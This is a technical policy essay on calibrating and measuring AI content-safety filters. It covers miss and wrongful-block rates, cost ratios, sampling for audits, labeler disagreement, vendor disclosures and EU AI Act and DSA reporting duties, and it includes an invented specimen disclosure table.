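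Newer filters are still miscalibrated. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues reported average gaps for 13 filters on seven test sets, including these:

| Filter | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 25.8% |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than the version before it. Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its probabilities were among the less reliable. LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own filter, and its lead doesn't hold for every kind of prompt. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, its gap was 15.1%, compared with 7.5% for Llama Guard 3.

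Temperature scaling worked much better in *Safety-Flag*, where it reduced the gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models differed, but the data probably mattered too. *Safety-Flag* fitted the correction on half of its items and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted it on one benchmark and applied it to the others. Operators would therefore do best to calibrate a filter on their own traffic.

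An operator with labeled messages can also choose a threshold without relying on the probabilities, by testing many thresholds and keeping the one whose errors have the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment when a classifier ranks items well but gives extreme scores. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS at LMU Munich, gives an example from bank lending in which the threshold with the lowest cost was far from the theoretical value of 0.75.

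### What if the ratio is wrong?

An operator might give a ratio of 20 one day and 10 or 40 on another, and each doubling of the ratio roughly halves the threshold. The effect on the product depends on how many messages score between the old and new thresholds.

The earlier example can show this. Its strict and lenient settings both fit a filter whose scores for harmless and harmful messages form bell curves of equal width. If a miss is really 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, these are the results of stating various ratios:

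| Stated ratio | Threshold | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 1,030 | 1,489 | 30,800 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4,200 | 822 | 20,600 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 7,280 | 606 | 19,400 |
| 40 | 2.4% | 12,180 | 434 | 20,900 |

Raising the ratio from 10 to 40 nearly triples the number of wrongful blocks and roughly halves the misses, so users would notice. But the total cost is only 6% to 8% above the minimum at either value, because near the best threshold the cost of extra errors of one kind is almost offset by having fewer of the other. Getting the ratio wrong by a factor of ten raises the total cost by 59%. An operator therefore needs to get the ratio roughly right, but doesn't need to choose between 20 and 25.

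### Harms that nobody wants to price

Any operator that runs a chatbot has accepted some finite number of blocked homework questions as equal in harm to one child's receiving instructions for suicide, whether or not anyone has written it down, though many people would refuse to name one. If the miss were infinitely bad, the threshold would be zero and the filter would block everything. Choosing the strict setting over the lenient one, for example, implies that the number is at least 9.

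A provider could use sample cases to work out how many times worse an operator considers a miss than a wrongful block. It might describe 100 similar messages, five of which are threats, and ask whether the filter should block all 100. If the operator says yes, the ratio is above 19. If the operator would allow all 100 when only one is a threat, the ratio is below 99. Asking about 100 messages with two threats would narrow the range, since the dividing line is then 49. The provider would have to repeat the questions for each category, and people may give inconsistent answers, but the ratio only has to be roughly right.

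This doesn't answer the deeper objection that some harms shouldn't be weighed against convenience at all. A provider can respect that view by banning the material outright. Even a ban needs a threshold, because the filter still has to separate banned messages from allowed ones.

### Costs that fall on other people

If a filter misses a threat, most of the harm falls on the person threatened, who may not be the operator's customer. An operator that considers only its own losses will set the ratio too low. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, estimated the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. That figure is reasonable for a company's budget but leaves out harm to anyone else. In Elkan's example, the bank has a reason to take fraud seriously because it is liable for the loss.

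A provider can deal with this by setting a minimum ratio for each category. If the minimum for self-harm instructions were 50, no operator could have a threshold above 1/51, or about 2%. The operator of the children's tutor could choose a ratio of 500, but the operator of the crime-fiction tool couldn't choose 5. Providers already impose some minimums, such as Google's permanent block on child sexual abuse material and Microsoft's requirement that operators get approval before turning a filter off. Those rules determine whether a filter runs, but a minimum ratio would also limit how lenient it could be.

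Wrongful blocks can also harm people the operator overlooks. Two of the models in *Safety-Flag* flagged a harmless sentence about how hard and freeing it had been to come out to one's parents. If such messages are a small share of traffic, blocking them does the operator little harm but could keep some users from talking about their lives. A provider could therefore also set a maximum ratio, or limit the false positive rate for particular groups.

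### Policies written in words

Several newer filters let operators write their policy in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models that read a developer's own policy and judge messages against it. The crime-fiction operator could write a policy that allows stabbings in a story but not threats against real people, a distinction no threshold can express. *LPG* (2026) notes that such filters don't need retraining when a policy changes, but they have to work out which clauses apply. It adds that filters that write out their reasoning can be more than ten times slower.

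A written policy defines what counts as an error but usually doesn't specify how to trade one kind against the other. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, gave several filters the same kind of task: to read a policy of 1 to 100 rules and decide whether an AI agent had broken any. Half of the 1,000 test cases were violations. From the published precision and recall, the error rates for three filters built to accept custom rules or definitions were:

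| Filter | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 14% | 71% |
| DynaGuard (4B) | 31% | 34% |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 45% | 27% |

An operator that switched from YuFeng-XGuard to the larger DynaGuard could therefore have three times as many harmless actions flagged without changing a word of its policy. All three were built mainly to judge conversations, which partly explains the high error rates. Feng and colleagues trained their own filter, AdaGuard, for agents. Its 4B version judged 89.3% of the cases correctly, but accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors were harmless actions flagged and how many were harmful actions missed.

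Following a policy is also a separate skill from recognizing harm. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that training a small model only on standard safety examples raised its average F1 from 41.0 to 79.6 on safety benchmarks, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on policies written by users. GPT-5 with the rule in its instructions also did worse on the FlexBench test than a filter trained to grade severity. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

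Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that finds the relevant part of an editable tree of policies and then judges the message against it. Together, the two steps take 240 milliseconds on average. The filter judged safety correctly in 93.7% of 7,033 test cases.

An operator could add a sentence to its policy saying that a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block. To follow it, the model would need a good estimate of its own uncertainty, and the operator couldn't easily tell whether it had complied. Mozilla.ai's guide to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard* has the model end its reply with either VIOLATION or SAFE, which leaves the operator no threshold to adjust. The operator would do better to define harm in the policy, have the filter estimate the probability of a violation, and calculate the threshold from how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block.

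### Adjustable weights for harms and benefits

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) lets operators adjust the value of particular consequences. For each request, the system lists the people who might be affected if a chatbot answered, the ways the answer could harm or benefit them, and the likely effects. It rates each effect's likelihood (low, medium or high) and extent (minor, significant, substantial or major), and labels whether the effect is immediate.

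The system multiplies the weights for each effect and adds up the results, with benefits offsetting harms. There are 28 weights, 16 of them for categories of harmful action such as violence, self-harm and defamation. An operator can set the weights by hand or fit them to examples that its staff have labeled. The crime-fiction operator could lower the weight for violence, and the tutor's operator could raise the weight for harm to children.

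Including benefits makes this a more detailed version of the cost rule. The cost of a wrongful block is the benefit the user loses, which the system estimates separately for each request. A question about the causes of the Rwandan genocide involves violence, but the user would learn something from the answer, which counts in favor of answering.

Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 labeled prompts, and the results suggest that operators should check fitted weights before accepting them. Defamation got the highest weight, above harm to children. Significant, substantial and major harms all counted equally, so the system ignored most differences in severity. Unlikely harms got a weight of almost zero, although under the cost rule a small chance of a very serious harm can justify a block. A benefit counted for only 7.6% as much as a harm. These weights reproduce the labels in one public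 dataset, and nobody chose them to express a set of values.

The system averaged an F1 of 81.2 on six public benchmarks, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard and 81.6 for GPT-4. It took 6.12 seconds per prompt, or about half that if it analyzed harms and benefits in parallel, while WildGuard took 0.22 seconds. That delay would be hard to accept in a chat, but the system could be useful for reviewing difficult cases. Li and colleagues caution that adding up harms and benefits isn't enough for safe decisions, partly because some values can't be measured on the same scale.

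## What would a provider have to measure?

A provider that promises to block at most 1 in 1,000 harmless messages has to test its filter on a lot of them. Testing 500 is not enough, because a filter with a false positive rate of 0.3%, three times the limit, would block none of the 500 in 22% of such tests.

### How many harmless messages are enough?

If a filter's true false positive rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* randomly drawn harmless messages without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs an *n* that makes this chance at most 5%:

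(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1%, that is 299 messages, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answers. If the tester wants to allow some mistakes, the test has to be larger:

| Wrong blocks allowed | Messages needed to show a rate below 1% | Messages needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
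| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |
| 10 | 1,693 | about 17,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before the test starts, because adding messages until the filter passed would give a bad filter several chances to pass by luck.

The smallest test is also hard for a good filter to pass. A filter with a true wrong-block rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would wrongly block at least one of the 2,995 messages, and so fail, 78% of the time. To give that filter about an 80% chance of passing, the provider would need to test about 19,400 messages and allow up to 12 wrong blocks.

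### Four categories and eight languages

A provider that makes the 0.1% promise separately for four categories of harm in eight languages has 32 rates to test. If no message can count toward more than one of them, the smallest test needs 95,840 messages. For 95% confidence that all 32 rates are below the limit at once, it needs about 6,460 messages for each, or 207,000 in total. (Finding out whether a filter serves one language worse than the others is a different calculation, which gave 200 to 800 cases per language.)

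Harmless messages can usually count toward several categories. A question about football is harmless in all four, and the filter rates it in all four, so 2,995 messages per language would be enough, or about 24,000 altogether. This works if the provider's promise covers ordinary traffic. If the provider also promises a rate for questions about war or medicine, it needs a separate sample of each. A message can't count toward two languages, because the filter may score its translation differently. Harmful messages are harder to share between categories, since testing the filter on threats doesn't measure how much sexual content it misses.

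To count wrong blocks, reviewers only need to label the messages the filter blocks, because a message it allows can't be a wrong block. In the earlier example, the lenient setting blocks about 4,500 of a million messages, so a test on 19,400 messages would give reviewers fewer than 90 to read. The tester can divide the number of wrong blocks by the total number of messages instead of the number of harmless ones, because so few messages are harmful that the rate hardly changes.

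### Why misses are harder to count

There is no such shortcut for measuring misses, because they are among the messages the filter allowed, which people seldom review. A tester can show that the miss rate is below 10% with only 29 harmful messages, if the filter catches all of them. But if 0.5% of traffic is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 5,800 random messages to find those 29.

Overall accuracy can look high even when a filter works badly, so a provider might be tempted to report it instead. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords, in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed wasn't toxic. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%,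 because most comments were harmless and it left them up. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate.

At the lenient setting in the earlier example, the filter allows about 995,500 messages, of which 1,500 are harmful. To estimate the number of harmful messages to within 20%, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 64,000 of the allowed messages, chosen at random. The annotators who worked for Ding and colleagues labeled about 25 items an hour from scratch and 90 with suggestions from a language model. At those speeds, the job would take about 2,500 hours from scratch or 700 with suggestions. Reviewers should be faster if they decide only whether a message is harmful, since those annotators also graded category and severity.

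A small sample can be misleading. If reviewers read 500 of the allowed messages, they would find nothing harmful 47% of the time, and they would then estimate a miss rate of zero when the true rate is 30%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the same problem in document searches, where a search looks perfect if the sample contains no missed documents.

### Sampling by score

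A tester can save labels by looking harder where misses are more likely. It sorts the allowed messages into bands by score, samples a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and then weights each result by the number of messages it represents. In this invented example, reviewers label 6,000 of the allowed messages:

| Score band | Messages allowed | Messages labeled | Harmful messages found | Messages each one represents | Estimated misses |
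|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 45 | 450 |
| Lowest | 895,500 | 3,000 | 1 | 298.5 | about 300 |

The estimate is about 1,650 misses. The filter caught 3,500 harmful messages, so the estimated miss rate is 1,650 / 5,150, or 32%, close to the true 30%. Without the weights, the estimate would be nearly 17,000 misses, because reviewers found 101 harmful messages among the 6,000 they read, and that share would be applied to all the allowed messages.

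The one harmful message in the lowest band accounts for 300 of the estimated misses. If the reviewers hadn't drawn it, the estimate would have been 28%. Across repeated samples of this kind, the estimate would usually fall between 22% and 37%, compared with 13% to 41% for 6,000 messages drawn at random. The range is much narrower, but still too wide to hold a provider to a miss rate of exactly 30%.

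Tests on real data show similar gains. Wei and colleagues needed up to half as many labels when they sampled by score. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a system that searches notes of meetings with businesses for passages about topics such as wages. When its developers sampled 60 passages from each of ten score bands, the spread of their estimates of the share of relevant passages the system caught fell from 0.034 to 0.014.

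Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that using scores to choose samples at the image-sharing platform Pinterest made violations 6 to 11 times more common in those samples. Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise, however. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score found many more violations than sampling in proportion to the score itself, but the margin of error was 2.9 times wider because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

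The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, as long as every message has some chance of selection and people decide which ones are harmful. With poor scores, the provider only has to label more messages to get the same precision. The provider should probably use a classifier other than the filter to form the bands, because the filter's worst misses are the harmful messages that it scores very low.

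A tester who reads only the tweets with high scores could still overlook much of the hate speech on Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful, and about half of those were in the top 3.2% of scores. About 1 tweet in 22 was hateful in that top group, compared with roughly 1 in 670 in the rest.

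Existing review records can't replace a random sample without correction. Moderators often review the highest-scoring items first, so low-scoring items are less likely to have a verdict. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) corrects for this by reweighting the score bands. The correction assumes that among items with the same score, the reviewed ones are no more likely to be harmful than the others. Reviews prompted by user reports would break this assumption, because people report the harmful items.

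### Whose labels count?

Suppose two trained reviewers disagree on 5% of messages. In a sample of 100,000, they disagree on 5,000, while a 0.1% limit allows only about 100 wrong blocks. Whether the filter meets the limit can depend on which reviewer is right about the messages it blocked. Say it blocked 450, and the reviewers agree that 300 were harmful and 60 harmless but disagree on the other 90. The false positive rate is 0.06% if those 90 count as harmful and 0.15% if they count as harmless, so the provider has kept its promise only in the first case.

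Disagreement of this size is common. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million decisions by moderators of 24 Reddit communities in *The Gray Area*. About one in seven decisions belonged to a case in which moderators had taken conflicting actions. Many of those cases involved a bot, but disputes among humans alone still made up 7.3% of all decisions. This figure only approximates how often moderators disagree. Most of the communities were political or controversial, which probably raises it, but moderators don't routinely check each other's decisions, which lowers it.

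Experts don't necessarily agree more, even on the most serious harms. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to messages about mental health, using the same written criteria. Their agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

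Averaging more ratings wouldn't settle this, because the psychiatrists had different views of good care. One put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Rating a reply on a five-point scale is harder than deciding whether to block it, so they might agree more often on what to block. But a provider that promised a miss rate for self-harm would still have to say whose judgment it used.

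The choice of labels also affects comparisons between languages. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, PolyGuard flagged 63% of the French sentences that resembled hate speech but were treated as harmless. The French speakers who had labeled the same sentences called 55% of them hateful, so by their standard many of those flags were correct.

Pinterest deals with disagreement by having specialists create a reference set of labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) uses this set to measure reviewers' accuracy separately from their agreement. Reviewers who agree with each other but not with the specialists have probably misunderstood the policy in the same way, while disagreement among reviewers may mean the policy is ambiguous.

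Such a check shows that one ordinary reviewer is far from accurate enough to verify a 0.1% rate. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, a single reviewer's false positive rate was 1.9 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote of three reviewers, so the single reviewer must have wrongly called at least 1.9% of the harmless items violations. The reference set probably has a larger share of difficult items than ordinary traffic, so the reviewer's rate on ordinary messages should be lower.

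Raters can also mislabel harmful text as harmless. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers rechecked 500 comments that experts had labeled. They thought 8% of the comments marked harmless might break a rule. If all of those comments did break a rule, a perfect filter tested on the experts' labels would appear to have a false positive rate of 8%. However, the researchers weren't trained raters, and they considered the experts' labels sound enough to use.

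Labeling errors distort estimates of misses even more, because misses are so rare. If *θ* is the true share of harmful items, *r* the share of those that the labeler recognizes, and *f* the share of harmless items it wrongly calls harmful, then

measured share = *r* × *θ* + *f* × (1 − *θ*)

Dobi and colleagues give the example of a labeler with an *r* of 90% and an *f* of 0.1%. If 0.1% of items are harmful, the measured share is 0.19%, almost twice the true share. In the score-band example, a labeler that recognized every harmful message but had the same *f* would add about 1,000 false misses to the 1,500 real ones, raising the estimated miss rate from 30% to 42%.

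A tester who knows *r* and *f* can correct for this by solving the equation for *θ*. But showing that *f* is below 0.1% would take at least 2,995 harmless items with reliable labels. It may be easier to have experts recheck every item the labeler called harmful in the low-scoring bands, since there will be only a few.

### Who supplies the messages?

The provider sees traffic from many products, so it is the only party likely to have enough messages in every category and language. It can also test a new filter before releasing it. Its measurements would support a claim such as "below 0.1% on our English traffic overall", but not a claim about any one product, because the crime-fiction tool could have ten times the average rate and barely affect the overall rate.

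A provider also has an interest in the result. Wei and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of their filters' accuracy but doesn't specify the measure, the labels or the test data. A company could therefore choose those that make it look best.

An operator can test the filter on messages from its own users, since that is the traffic it cares about. A class of thirty pupils who each ask the homework tutor ten questions a day would reach 2,995 messages within ten school days. But the messages wouldn't be independent, because one pupil with a war project could account for most of the wrong blocks, so messages from several schools would be better than more from the same class. Misses would take much longer to measure, because even if 0.5% of the messages were harmful, the class would send only one or two harmful messages a day.

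The operator also has to pay reviewers and decide whether they may read children's messages. It could label the messages itself and give the provider only the counts. The operator should draw the sample from all incoming messages, before the filter acts on them. Bista and colleagues warn that messages already confirmed as harmless are a biased sample, because each got its label through some earlier check. In the extreme case, an operator that used only messages the current filter had allowed would measure a false positive rate of zero.

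An independent tester can run several companies' filters on the same items and has less reason to favor one of them, but it has trouble getting realistic messages. Tonneau and colleagues could measure hate speech on Twitter because the company gave researchers broad access to public posts at the time. Conversations with a homework tutor are private, so an outsider usually has to write its own test messages or use public collections.

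Such a test can show that one filter misses fewer of those items than another, but not how often either will fail on a particular product. In the Twitter study, filters did worse on representative tweets than earlier work on curated collections had suggested, largely because merely offensive posts were much more common in real traffic. An operator could get an independent and relevant figure by hiring a tester to label a random sample of its traffic, if user privacy allows it.

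### What each kind of request requires

The three ways of stating risk tolerance need different evidence:

| | Strength label | Target error rate | Cost-weighted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | A severity grade for each item, if the levels describe severity | For wrong blocks, labels for the blocked messages; for misses, a sample of the allowed ones too | Labels for messages that score near the threshold |
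| Calibrated scores | Only if the levels are supposed to represent probabilities | Not needed | Needed, unless the provider finds the cheapest threshold by trial |
| Base rate | Not needed to apply the label | Not needed to limit either rate | Needed, unless the scores already reflect the operator's traffic |
| After each update | Check that items still get the right grades | Reset the threshold on one sample and test it on another | Recalibrate the scores and check them near the threshold |

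A strength label is the easiest of the three for a provider to offer, because the provider doesn't have to measure either error rate. Checking that the label keeps its meaning takes more work, because reviewers have to agree on how severe a message is as well as whether it is harmful.

To check a target for wrong blocks, the provider needs many messages but few labels. It also needs a separate sample of harmless messages to set the threshold, as in the conformal method. Adding a target for misses makes the evaluation far more expensive.

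For a cost-weighted policy, the scores need to be accurate mainly around the threshold. In the earlier example, where a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, the provider has to check that about 4.8% of the messages with scores near the threshold are harmful. Labeling 500 of those messages would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. That is probably good enough, since getting the ratio wrong by a factor of two barely increases the combined harm from misses and wrongful blocks. More serious harms require more labels. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the threshold is 0.5%, and the same relative precision takes about 5,000 labels.

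The provider has to repeat all three evaluations when the filter changes. Running the old and new filters side by side reduces the labeling, as long as the provider hasn't used the saved messages to train or tune the new filter. A large company can repeat its measurements often. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, mostly with language models, and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the share of views that go to violating content.

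The provider shouldn't change the labeler at the same time as the filter. In one of Pinterest's comparisons, one language model caught 14 percentage points less of the violating content than a single human reviewer, while another caught 4 points more. If a provider switched from one to the other while updating its filter, its estimate of how much the filter misses could change a lot even if the filter's performance hadn't. Pinterest therefore tests every new labeling model against its specialists' labels first.

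Between full evaluations, a provider could estimate the share of harmful messages with a method from *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) that needs less labeling. Reviewers or a trusted model label a sample once to find what share of each score band is harmful, and later estimates need only a count of the messages in each band. To compare an old filter with a new one, the provider would have to use scores from a third model that the update doesn't change. It would still need new labels whenever the messages changed enough to alter those shares.

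## What would a provider have to publish?

An operator choosing between two settings needs both error rates at each setting, for the categories and languages that matter to its users. It also needs to know when the provider measured them and on what messages. The developer guides from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI don't give this information for any setting.

### What the four companies disclose now

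The table compares the companies' main developer documents for their filters:

| | Amazon Guardrails | Google's Gemini filters | Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI's moderation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | Not given | Not given | Levels defined in words, with examples | Not given |
| Error rates at each setting | None | None | None | None |
| Results by category | None | None | None | One figure each, for text |
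| Results by language | One figure for 14 languages together | None | None | None |
| Test data | AWS's own tests | Not described | Not described | Named public datasets |
| Version | Automatic updates | Same as the Gemini model's | None given | Dated model, tested September 2024 |

AWS comes closest to giving error rates. In the launch announcement that HKU SPACE reproduces, AWS says the Standard tier catches over 78% of harmful content in the 14 most common languages, with a balanced accuracy of over 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items allowed. If the figures were exactly 78% and 88%, the filter would allow 98% of harmless items (2 × 88 − 78) and wrongly block 2%. But "over 78%" could mean almost 79%, and "over 88%" could mean almost 89%, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from almost 0% to about 3%. On the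 product with 995,000 harmless messages, that could mean anywhere from hardly any wrong blocks to about 30,000.

According to the announcement, the Standard tier also improved recall by more than 15% and balanced accuracy by more than 7% over the older Classic tier. If these are percentage points, the share of harmless items allowed fell by about one point, so wrong blocks increased. If AWS rounded the figures down or meant relative increases, wrong blocks may have decreased. An operator deciding whether to switch tiers would want to know which happened.

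AWS's advertising is less precise still. Its product page says the filters can block up to 88% of harmful text and images, while a post on the AWS News Blog says they detect such content with up to 88% accuracy. These are different measures, and where harmful content is rare, a filter with 88% accuracy would be less accurate than one that blocks nothing. "Up to" also means that both figures are best cases, but an operator needs to know the filters' typical performance.

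OpenAI is the only one of the four to name its test data. It links to a public dataset, and the filter is free, so an operator could rerun the test and count the errors at the threshold where the filter flags content. But the published figures cover only text, though the filter also checks images for six of its 13 categories. OpenAI also says its latest update improved accuracy in 40 languages but doesn't say how accurate the filter is in any of them.

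Amazon's filters have no dated versions that an operator could match to a test result. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says the company updates the underlying models periodically and automatically, and recommends that customers keep testing. Microsoft gives operators similar advice and warns of general limitations in its transparency note.

AWS publishes AI Service Cards, which describe a service's intended uses, limitations and design choices. The cards that AWS (2024) announced in December 2024 covered text, image and video models, but not Guardrails. Such a card would be a sensible place to publish a filter's error rates.

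Operators are getting better tools for measuring the error rates on their own. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, describes a newer Amazon interface that returns a severity score from 0 to 1 in each category. With enough labeled messages, an operator can use such scores to calculate both error rates at any threshold. But thousands of operators would be repeating work that the provider could do once.

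### A specimen disclosure

The following page would let an operator choose a setting. The filter and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Example Filter 4.2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version | Released September 1, 2026; no changes until retirement |
| Test dates | August 3–14, 2026 |
| Settings | "Blocks least", "Middle" and "Blocks most"; the version notes list the score cut-offs for each category and language |
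| Harmless sample | 20,000 random harmless messages per language from customers' traffic, plus 2,000 passages of violent fiction in English |
| Harmful sample | 400 messages per category and language from a shared test set |
| Labels | Two reviewers per message, using the published definitions; a specialist settled disagreements |
| Updates | 60 days' notice, then 90 days with both versions available. New cut-offs keep false positive rates within the ranges below. Miss rates may change, and the notice includes the new ones |
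| Not covered | Deliberate attempts to get past the filter; languages not listed |

Share of harmless messages blocked, with 95% confidence intervals (invented):

| Category and sample | Blocks least | Middle | Blocks most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, English | 0.05% (0.02–0.09) | 0.20% (0.14–0.27) | 1.00% (0.87–1.15) |
| Violence, Portuguese | 0.08% (0.05–0.13) | 0.30% (0.23–0.39) | 1.40% (1.24–1.57) |
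| Self-harm, English | 0.03% (0.01–0.07) | 0.10% (0.06–0.15) | 0.60% (0.50–0.72) |
| Self-harm, Portuguese | 0.06% (0.03–0.10) | 0.25% (0.19–0.33) | 1.20% (1.05–1.36) |
| Violence, English fiction | 3.0% (2.3–3.8) | 10.0% (8.8–11.4) | 30.0% (28.0–32.0) |

Share of harmful messages missed, with 95% confidence intervals (invented):

| Category and language | Blocks least | Middle | Blocks most |
|---|---|---|---|
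| Violence, English | 40% (35–45) | 25% (21–29) | 10% (7–13) |
| Violence, Portuguese | 45% (40–50) | 30% (26–35) | 15% (12–19) |
| Self-harm, English | 35% (30–40) | 20% (16–24) | 8% (6–11) |
| Self-harm, Portuguese | 50% (45–55) | 35% (30–40) | 18% (15–22) |

Suppose the homework tutor has pupils in London and Lisbon. At the middle setting, the filter misses 20% of self-harm content in English and 35% in Portuguese. Moving Portuguese to the strictest setting cuts its miss rate to 18% but raises the share of harmless messages blocked from 0.25% to 1.2%. If the provider publishes these figures, the operator can decide whether to accept that increase before changing the setting.

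The intervals show which promises the provider can support. At the most lenient setting, the false positive rate for violence in English is below 0.1% even at the top of its range, so the provider could promise to wrongly block at most 1 in 1,000 harmless messages. It couldn't support the same promise for self-harm in English at the middle setting, where the measured rate is 0.1% but the true rate could be 0.15%.

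An operator that turns on several categories also needs a combined rate, because any of them can block a message. With violence and self-harm both at the strictest setting, the filter would wrongly block between 1.0% and 1.6% of harmless English messages, depending on how often the two categories block the same messages. The provider could offer a calculator for the combined rate.

A filter with four categories, eight languages and three settings has 192 error rates. The page could show the rates for the operator's languages and link to a file with the rest. The file should include counts as well as percentages. Wei and colleagues point out that four counts (harmful items caught and missed, harmless items blocked and allowed) are enough to calculate any of the usual measures.

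### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires something similar, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Davenport's *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* quotes Article 13, which requires a high-risk system's instructions to state its "level of accuracy, including its metrics". The provider must have tested this figure, and customers must be able to expect it in use. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change the system's accuracy, which for a filter would presumably include an unfamiliar language.

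SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control among the high-risk areas. Content filtering isn't one of them, so a company that sells a general-use filter probably doesn't have to declare its accuracy under Article 13.

The filter could still be part of a high-risk system. If the homework tutor also graded pupils' work, it might qualify as a high-risk educational system. The Act would then treat the tutor's operator as the system's provider and make it responsible for the declaration. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components for such a system to agree in writing with the provider on what information they will give it. The operator could use this to ask its filter supplier for error rates, although the Article doesn't mention error rates specifically.

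These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed areas and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. It also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. The Act covers companies based outside the EU if they sell AI systems there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by moving its headquarters.

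Since December 2, 2026, one of that year's changes to the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's introductory text, these safeguards can include content filters, and adequate measures "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. A provider would need to measure misses in some way to demonstrate that, but the text sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't require the provider to publish its results. The text also doesn't mention measuring wrong blocks, so a provider worried about this ban has more reason to measure misses.

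### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, covers filters' mistakes more directly. Article 15, in the European Union's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires providers to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission, this duty has applied since February 17, 2024, with an exemption for most small companies. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break the figures down by official EU language.

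The duty falls on the service that moderates its users' content, not on the company that supplied the filter. If a large forum used OpenAI's moderation model, the forum, not OpenAI, would have to report on the model's accuracy. The forum could ask OpenAI for accuracy figures, but the filter's results on the forum's own posts would be more relevant than OpenAI's tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for these reports. Platforms must give the accuracy, precision and recall of each classifier, but the false positive rate appears only as an example of what they might discuss in a free-text field. The template also specifies recall "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall depends on the items a filter misses, and a platform that looked only at removed items would always find a recall of 100%.

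### What the first common reports show

The eight largest social media platforms in the EU first used the template for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the results in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

The three measures can serve as a check on each other. If *A* is the accuracy, *P* the precision and *R* the recall on the same set of items, the share of those items that were harmful must be

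(1 − *A*) / ((1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*)

The last column applies this formula to the platforms' figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | about 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
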